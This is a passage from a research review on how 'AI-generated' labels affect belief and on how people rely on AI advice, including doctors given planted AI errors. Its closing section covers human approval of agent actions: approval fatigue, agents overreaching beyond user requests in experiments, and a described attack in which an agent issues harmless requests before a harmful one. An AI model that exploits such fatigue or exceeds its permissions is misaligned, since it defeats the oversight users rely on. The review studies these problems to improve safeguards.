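| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 in the US | −0.4 on a 100-point scale, not significant | Support for the policy: +0.1 on a 100-point scale, not significant |

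AI labels lowered rated accuracy by between 2% and 4% of the scale's range in the experiments by Altay and Gilardi and by Wang and colleagues. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labelling false headlines as "false" lowered combined ratings of accuracy and sharing by 0.56 points, more than three times as much as the AI label did.

The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount, regardless of whether a journalist or ChatGPT had written them. When no headline had a label, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the journalists' originals. The label therefore roughly cancelled out this advantage.

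The wording of a label also matters. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. In their second experiment, with 4,356 people, a label combining the AI notice with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so a drop in belief was always an improvement, and the results don't show how the same labels would affect belief in honest images.

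A systematic review, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found only 10 studies of AI disclosures in journalism, and several of them changed the stated author at the same time as the disclosure.

### Ratings and opinions

How accurate people think an article is doesn't determine whether it changes their opinion. Wang and colleagues' label lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy and their interest in the policy, but not their support for it. They suggest that support depends on settled political views, which a single article hardly changes. However, they measured support only after people had read the article. If the article persuaded nobody, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring views before and after reading.

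This distinction can't explain all of the disagreement, because Gallegos and colleagues found no significant drop in rated accuracy either. Their standard errors imply that the AI label changed rated accuracy by between about −2.7 and +2.0 points out of 100, compared with no label. Their study could have missed an effect as small as the one in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, about 2.4% of the scale, but probably not one as large as the 4.1% drop Wang and colleagues found.

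The content may explain the rest. Gallegos and colleagues' messages named their sources, so readers had more to judge than the author. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which people trusted news articles less when a label attributed them to AI. Much of this effect disappeared when the label came with a list of the AI's sources.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, misleading claims about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed them to a human or to an AI. People's ability to recognise a good argument may therefore not fully explain the earlier results.

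The clearest evidence that a label can affect persuasion comes from conversations. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Some participants were told that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among those told it was an AI and about 13 among those told it was a person, a difference of 5.88 points. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

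An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues used much the same method with conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health is a more personal subject and people have become warier of chatbots. Their method may also have exaggerated the gap. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. These people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If so, removing them from only one group would make the human label look more effective than it was.

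The broader evidence is closer to Gallegos and colleagues' result. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less influence on people's stated intentions.

### Labels that people overlook

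In Gallegos and colleagues' study, the label introduced the message, so participants were unlikely to miss it. A small notice under a picture is easier to overlook, and some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they hadn't seen it at first.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025, *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*) gave 2,870 people in the UK the same news article with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a label. They then offered everyone a weekly newsletter from the same publisher. The sign-up rate was between 36.5% and 39.3% in every group, and neither the type of image nor the label made a significant difference.

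Without a credit line, 47.2% of participants thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and crediting the press agency reduced this only to 42.9%. People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that belief about the image drives demand. But they didn't assign those beliefs at random, and they asked about them after the newsletter offer. Someone who already distrusted the publisher might both refuse the newsletter and suspect the photograph.

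### When readers take "AI-generated" to mean "false"

An "AI-generated" label describes how an item was made, and readers have to guess what that implies about its truth. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of the label. The label had no significant effect when they defined it to mean that AI had only improved the style of a journalist's article, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they defined it to mean that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, ratings fell about as much as they did with no definition. People who see the label without a definition therefore seem to assume that no journalist was involved.

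Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, directly tested whether people use the label as a shortcut for deciding what is true. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge news posts with either human-made or AI-generated pictures. Both true and false claims appeared with both kinds of picture.

A control group saw no labels. In the other groups, most or all of the AI pictures were labeled, and some participants also saw labels on pictures that weren't AI-generated. The labels helped people reject false claims illustrated by AI pictures, which they did 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to reject true claims illustrated by AI pictures.

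To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a person rated true, F is the share of false claims they rated true, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guessed at random would score 0 on average. The control group scored 0.47 and the groups with labels scored 0.41, a small difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The labels did not improve people's overall ability to recognise true claims, and may have slightly reduced it.

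Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts that were either correct or false. According to The Debrief's *AI-generated content*, the AI label made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. The increase for false posts conflicts with the larger experiments by Altay and Gilardi and by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which labels lowered belief in false items, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

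### Do labels make everything else more believable?

Research on fact-checking has found that warning labels on some false stories can make people believe unlabelled stories more, because readers assume someone has checked those. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that it persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

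AI labels could similarly lead readers to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic and therefore true. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in either of their experiments. In the second, labels on other headlines changed ratings of unlabelled ones by 0.04 points on the six-point scale. The interval ran from −0.04 to 0.11, and its upper end is only about 2% of the scale's range.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues did find signs of the effect. When some pictures had AI labels, people were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures. But they were no more likely to believe true claims shown with human-made pictures, which we would expect if a missing label made everything more credible.

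The two results may differ because people treat an unlabelled photograph as proof that something happened, whereas an unlabelled headline is only a claim. So far there is some evidence of an implied truth effect for pictures but none for headlines. Neither experiment lasted long enough for people to get used to seeing labels everywhere, which is when they would have the most reason to find a missing label meaningful.

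An AI label has a larger effect when people think they are seeing both AI and human work. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, attributing a human-written Airbnb profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Longoni and colleagues found that calling human-written headlines AI-generated lowered their rated accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when each person saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when people saw both "AI" and "human" labels. If everything in a reader's feed carried the same AI label, the label might soon have little effect.

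### The penalty for being honest

Labels also affect how people judge whoever used the AI. Schilke and Reimann studied this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that people consistently had less trust in others who disclosed using AI. According to a summary by the company Datbot, investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18% and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20%.

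Disclosing AI use lowered trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use.

This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI when they are unlikely to be caught. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, for example, hiding it would lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. Reliable detection would weaken this incentive, but detectors often miss paraphrased text.

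Field data show a similar negative effect on social media. *Made with AI* (2025) combines six experiments with an analysis of responses to TikTok posts after the platform introduced AI disclosures. Science Says' summary, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, reports a 7% to 8% loss of likes, based on about a million posts. People felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort, and the paper rules out lower perceived quality as the reason. A like expresses approval, so these figures are weak evidence of whether people believed the posts.

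### The case for labels that change nobody's mind

Defenders of labelling can accept all of this and reply that labels have purposes besides making messages less persuasive. People may have a right to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading, just as they may want to know who paid for an advertisement they agree with. Most of the participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment wanted AI-generated content to carry a label. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants rated an "AI-generated" label 0.65 standard deviations higher than a "misleading" label at explaining how an image was made.

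Labels can also help hold people accountable. If one company used a model to write a thousand letters to a legislator, labels could help staff or journalists discover the campaign, even if each letter remained just as persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues mention that labels might also help people choose what to read and limit the spread of AI-generated material, though they didn't test either use. Their Stanford HAI policy brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), recommends other measures alongside labels, such as media literacy education.

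An unchanged opinion does not prove over-trust, which means believing a source more than its reliability warrants. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the errors in their messages, so readers who gave the AI version as much weight as the human one were not making a mistake. A label that persuaded them to ignore accurate evidence would have left them worse informed. Wang and colleagues find their result encouraging because a government could label its AI-written material honestly without making it less effective.

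A propagandist could do the same, though, and lose little by complying with the law. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling a claim as false when the aim is to stop people from believing it. That works better, but someone has to check the claim first, and software that detects AI-generated text can't do that.

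## Do people follow advice less when they know it comes from AI?

An AI label often has little effect on how closely people follow advice, and in some experiments people follow advice more closely when they think it came from an algorithm. People can rate a message as less accurate and still do what it recommends. The larger problem is that people struggle to tell an AI system's good advice from its bad advice, and a label that is the same on both can't help them tell the difference.

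### How researchers measure reliance on advice

In the usual experiment, participants make an estimate, see some advice, and then give a final answer. The weight of advice is how far they moved towards the advice, divided by how far away it was:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the purchasing manager at the pump manufacturer expects to need 100 seals next year. An AI agent recommends 200, and the manager orders 150. The order moved 50 of the 100 seals toward the recommendation, so the weight on the advice is 50 / 100 = 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1.

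*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) explains that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move their own estimate about halfway toward the advice, because averaging two estimates tends to cancel some of the errors. Most people move only 30% to 35% of the way, so they give advice too little weight even when it comes from another person.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting right advice, and the same person can do both. If an agent is right 80% of the time and the manager follows it 80% of the time, the manager may still be following all of the wrong advice and rejecting some of the right advice.

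Over-reliance on machines, also called automation bias, is the habit of accepting a system's output without checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people had to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 predictions of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus in ten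 further rounds.

The model predicted more accurately than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This included people who had seen both the model's and a human's results, although 83% of them had seen the model do better.

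Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes. In the first experiment, those who had seen it work rated their confidence in it at 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 for those who hadn't. Seeing people make larger mistakes did not consistently lower participants' confidence in people. Dietvorst and colleagues call the reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

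Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They gave all participants in an experiment the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| Task | Participants | Advice from "an algorithm" | Advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
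| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one person would find another attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

They named this "algorithm appreciation". They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would follow the algorithm less.

People relied too little on the advice even when they thought it came from an algorithm. In the first task, the advice was that a man weighed 163 pounds, and he actually weighed 164, so people who trusted the algorithm more were also more accurate.

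The two findings are compatible. The participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had never seen the algorithm make a mistake, and those in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who hadn't seen the model work also tended to choose it over a person. People seem fairly willing to trust an algorithm at first, but quickly lose that trust when they see it fail. Pride in one's own judgement also matters. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

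This kind of aversion depends on feedback. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments learned the right answer seconds after each prediction. A purchasing manager who accepts an agent's wrong advice about a seal may not find out for months, and may never connect the resulting leak to the advice. Long experience with an AI agent might therefore reduce trust less than 15 rounds of predictions in a laboratory.

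Two large reviews from 2025 support the view that context determines whether people follow AI advice less. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and saw no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they preferred a person. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, 0.21 standard deviations, which depended heavily on the context and on how researchers had run the study. Choosing a seal doesn't require tailoring to an individual, so on this evidence the manager would probably accept advice from an AI agent that seemed competent.

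### What people say and what they do

When researchers ask people directly, most say that they would rather have advice from a person. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 62.9. Technology and software was the only topic on which they leaned towards AI, and dating was the one on which they leaned furthest towards people. (Language models also state more trust in human experts than in algorithms, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026).)

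Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. ChatGPT had actually drafted all the answers, and a doctor had checked them. In the first of two studies, the AI label lowered the answers' rated reliability by 0.28 standard deviations. The second study also asked how willing people would be to follow the advice. The AI label lowered willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations, whether or not it said a doctor had revised the answers.

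The only behaviour that Reis and colleagues measured showed no sign of the aversion that appeared in the ratings. At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, and 19.3% did so for the doctor, 18.5% for the chatbot and 22.9% for the combination. Neither alternative differed significantly from the doctor. However, saving a link is a much smaller commitment than taking a medicine, and the participants were judging advice to imaginary patients.

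People's preference for human advice also seems to weaken when they can read the advice itself. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the New York Times. Of the participants who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% wanted advice from a human expert rather than an AI such as ChatGPT. Another group read both the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, with correct labels, and 53.2% preferred the columnist's. This fell to 46.3% when the labels were removed.

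The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is partly due to the different questions the groups answered: the first group said whom they would like to hear from, and the second said which answer was more useful. The last two figures come from groups that did the same task, so the difference between them, about seven points, is an estimate of the label's effect.

In other experiments the label made even less difference. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of its answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Participants judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one person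 instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

The advice changed people's judgements in both versions, by almost the same amount under both labels. The difference between the labels came closest to significance in the bridge version (p = 0.054). Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without any advice. But the judgements they claimed they would have made still depended on which advice they had read, so many had evidently not noticed its influence.

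Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later name both the adviser and the advice. The label's small effect therefore isn't due to people missing the label. However, the people excluded from the analysis may have been less attentive and might have responded differently.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that advice from ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. The effect extended beyond moral questions, but it had limits; for example, advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

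The content of advice may matter more than its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but the difference was modest compared with the effect of how intuitive the advice seemed. Judging advice by how intuitive it seems is a poor way to detect errors, because advice is most valuable when it corrects a mistake, and a correction will often seem counterintuitive to the person making the mistake.

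### When doctors get wrong advice

Medical trials are a harder test, because the participants are professionals and the questions have right answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

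Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

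The trial's report attributes this loss to automation bias, but some of it probably came from missing out on good advice. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, while the doctors who received planted errors had it on only three. A third group without AI would have shown how much worse wrong advice is than none. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

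In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

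Chanda and colleagues measured over-reliance and under-reliance only where the advice could make a difference:

- When the doctor was wrong and the system was right (171 cases), doctors adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time.
- When the doctor was right and the system was wrong (48 cases), doctors kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

In 61 cases, doctors rejected advice that would have corrected them, and in 17 they gave up a right answer for bad advice. The two error rates were almost identical, but under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers because the system was usually right when it disagreed with the doctors. A programme designed only to make these doctors more sceptical could easily have lowered their accuracy.

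Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. For example, the 17 harmful changes are 35% of the 48 cases where that mistake was possible, but 2% of all 736 decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't change how often they were misled, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

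*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a wrong AI prediction to a patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 observations, a much lower rate of 0.2%. That rate is low mostly because the model was accurate, with wrong predictions in only 120 observations. Of those wrong predictions, 10% did harm, which is still low and shows that professionals can resist bad advice.

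### Why a general warning can make decisions worse

A label that lowers trust in all advice also lowers trust in good advice. Suppose the purchasing manager has to decide whether various seals fit the company's pumps. The agent's advice is right 80% of the time, and the manager alone would be right 60% of the time, whether or not the agent is. If the manager follows the advice with probability f, the share of correct decisions is:

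0.8f + 0.6(1 − f)

Suppose an AI's advice is right 80% of the time and a manager's own judgment is right 60% of the time. If the manager follows the advice in 90% of cases, they make the right decision in 72% + 6% = 78% of cases. If an "AI-generated" label makes them more cautious about good and bad advice alike, and they follow it in only 70% of cases, the total falls to 56% + 18% = 74%.

Now suppose instead that a cue appears only when the advice is wrong, and that the manager then follows the advice 40% of the time. When the advice is right, which is 80% of the time, the manager is right 96% of the time, by following it or by reaching the same answer alone. When the advice is wrong, the manager rejects it 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, so the manager is right in 36% of the cases where the advice is wrong. Overall, the manager is right 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84% of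 the time.

| What the manager sees | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Advice with a general label | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| Advice with a cue only when it is wrong | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| Advice with a cue that also lowers trust in right advice | 70% | 40% | 77.6% |

No general label could raise the total above 80%, because a manager who can't tell good advice from bad does best by following all of it. The selective cue raises the total above the agent's own accuracy, but it has to be precise. As the last row shows, if the cue also makes the manager follow only 70% of the right advice, the manager does slightly worse than with no cue.

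A general label helps when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement. If the agent were right only half the time, the label would raise the share of correct decisions from 51% to 53%. This may be why warnings about AI seemed more sensible when models were weaker. As models improve, people who reject their advice miss more good advice.

People rarely combine their own judgment with AI's in the ideal way. According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model, but not when the model was better.

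### Cues, sources and answering first

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the selective cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, color-coded red, amber or green. The rating averaged assessments by three models from different families.

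Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably accounted for more of the improvement, since the benchmark figure was the same for every case and couldn't help a doctor decide which recommendations to doubt.

Planted errors may make this method look more effective than it is, however. The researchers chose those errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make them too. Models often share the mistakes they make naturally, and a shared mistake would get a green light. The traffic light needs a test on errors that ChatGPT made by itself.

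Specific warnings can work in a similar way. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites an experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust an AI system's forecasts for unusual cases. A standard disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is the same on every answer, so it probably has the same effect as the general label in the example, if people notice it.

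Showing sources lets people check advice, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors rated whether each source supported the system's answer. The table shows how these ratings related to the doctors' decisions.

| Situation | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
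| Doctor right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Relying more on supported answers was reasonable, because they were more often correct. On questions that three doctors had rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. The danger was that wrong answers sometimes seemed to have support too. In 15 of 23 such cases, doctors abandoned their own correct answer.

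These results don't prove that the sources caused the changes. All the doctors saw sources, and a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it. The numbers for wrong advice are also small. But a cited source isn't enough if the reader misjudges what it supports. An agent that recommends part B could quote the line of the datasheet that gives its pressure rating, which the manager could check more easily than a link to a 40-page document.

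Explanations can also fail to protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Another common proposal is to have people answer before they see the advice. This gives them an answer to compare with the advice and makes any disagreement visible. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and they still gave up a third of their right answers when the system was wrong. Since nobody saw the advice first, the study doesn't show whether the order helped. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary resources, but people working with the AI were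 not clearly better than the AI alone. Committing to an answer could also make people more reluctant to abandon it, which would increase under-reliance.

All of these measures take time, even labelling advice as AI-generated. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate advice when it came from AI. In the second of two experiments, they also agreed with it less on difficult questions, where help is often most useful. People therefore don't necessarily take extra care with the advice that needs it. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors in a trial by Goh and colleagues made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4 but took longer.

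### When people approve an agent's actions

The usual safeguard for agents that act is to ask a person's permission before a risky step. Each request is in effect advice to approve the step. Over time, people may start approving requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 showing that few people read the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that they tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. AI agents add a difficulty, because a request may not include the information a person needs to judge it. For example, "Order 140 of part B" looks the same whether the part number came from an engineer or a fraudster.

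Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so how often people catch dangerous ones is a better test of carelessness. According to Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's comparison blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline.

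The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why fresh reviewers missed five out of six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may have expected the agent to be right. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so people seem to object to proposals they can understand. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default on several of its subscription plans. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its comparison, so an independent test would be valuable.

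Some people turn approvals off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it; some cases involved both. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

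An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

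The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

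These figures imply that asking people to approve each action worked best, but about 40% of the unwanted actions still went ahead, compared with about 46% under the model's review and about 60% under the rules. Reducing the number of requests didn't make people examine the remaining ones more carefully. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risks. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

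The automated reviewer did much worse here than Anthropic's classifier did on dangerous commands, but the tasks differ. A command that deletes a disk is dangerous whoever asked for it, while an email to a colleague is a problem only if the user didn't want to send it. A model may find the second kind of error harder to recognise.

Improving approval requests could help more than reducing their number. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns developers not to interpret repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A tool that widened an agent's permissions after 50 approvals could be responding to the user's fatigue rather than their trust. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by having an agent make many harmless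 requests before a harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect such attacks.

The Singapore document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. This can work well for writing code, where a person can usually reverse a bad change, but it works badly for payments, which may go through before anyone interrupts.

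The pump manufacturer could let software handle routine steps and ask the purchasing manager only about orders that nobody can cancel. It could occasionally insert a wrong order to check whether the manager reads the requests, and the software would stop that order if the manager approved it.
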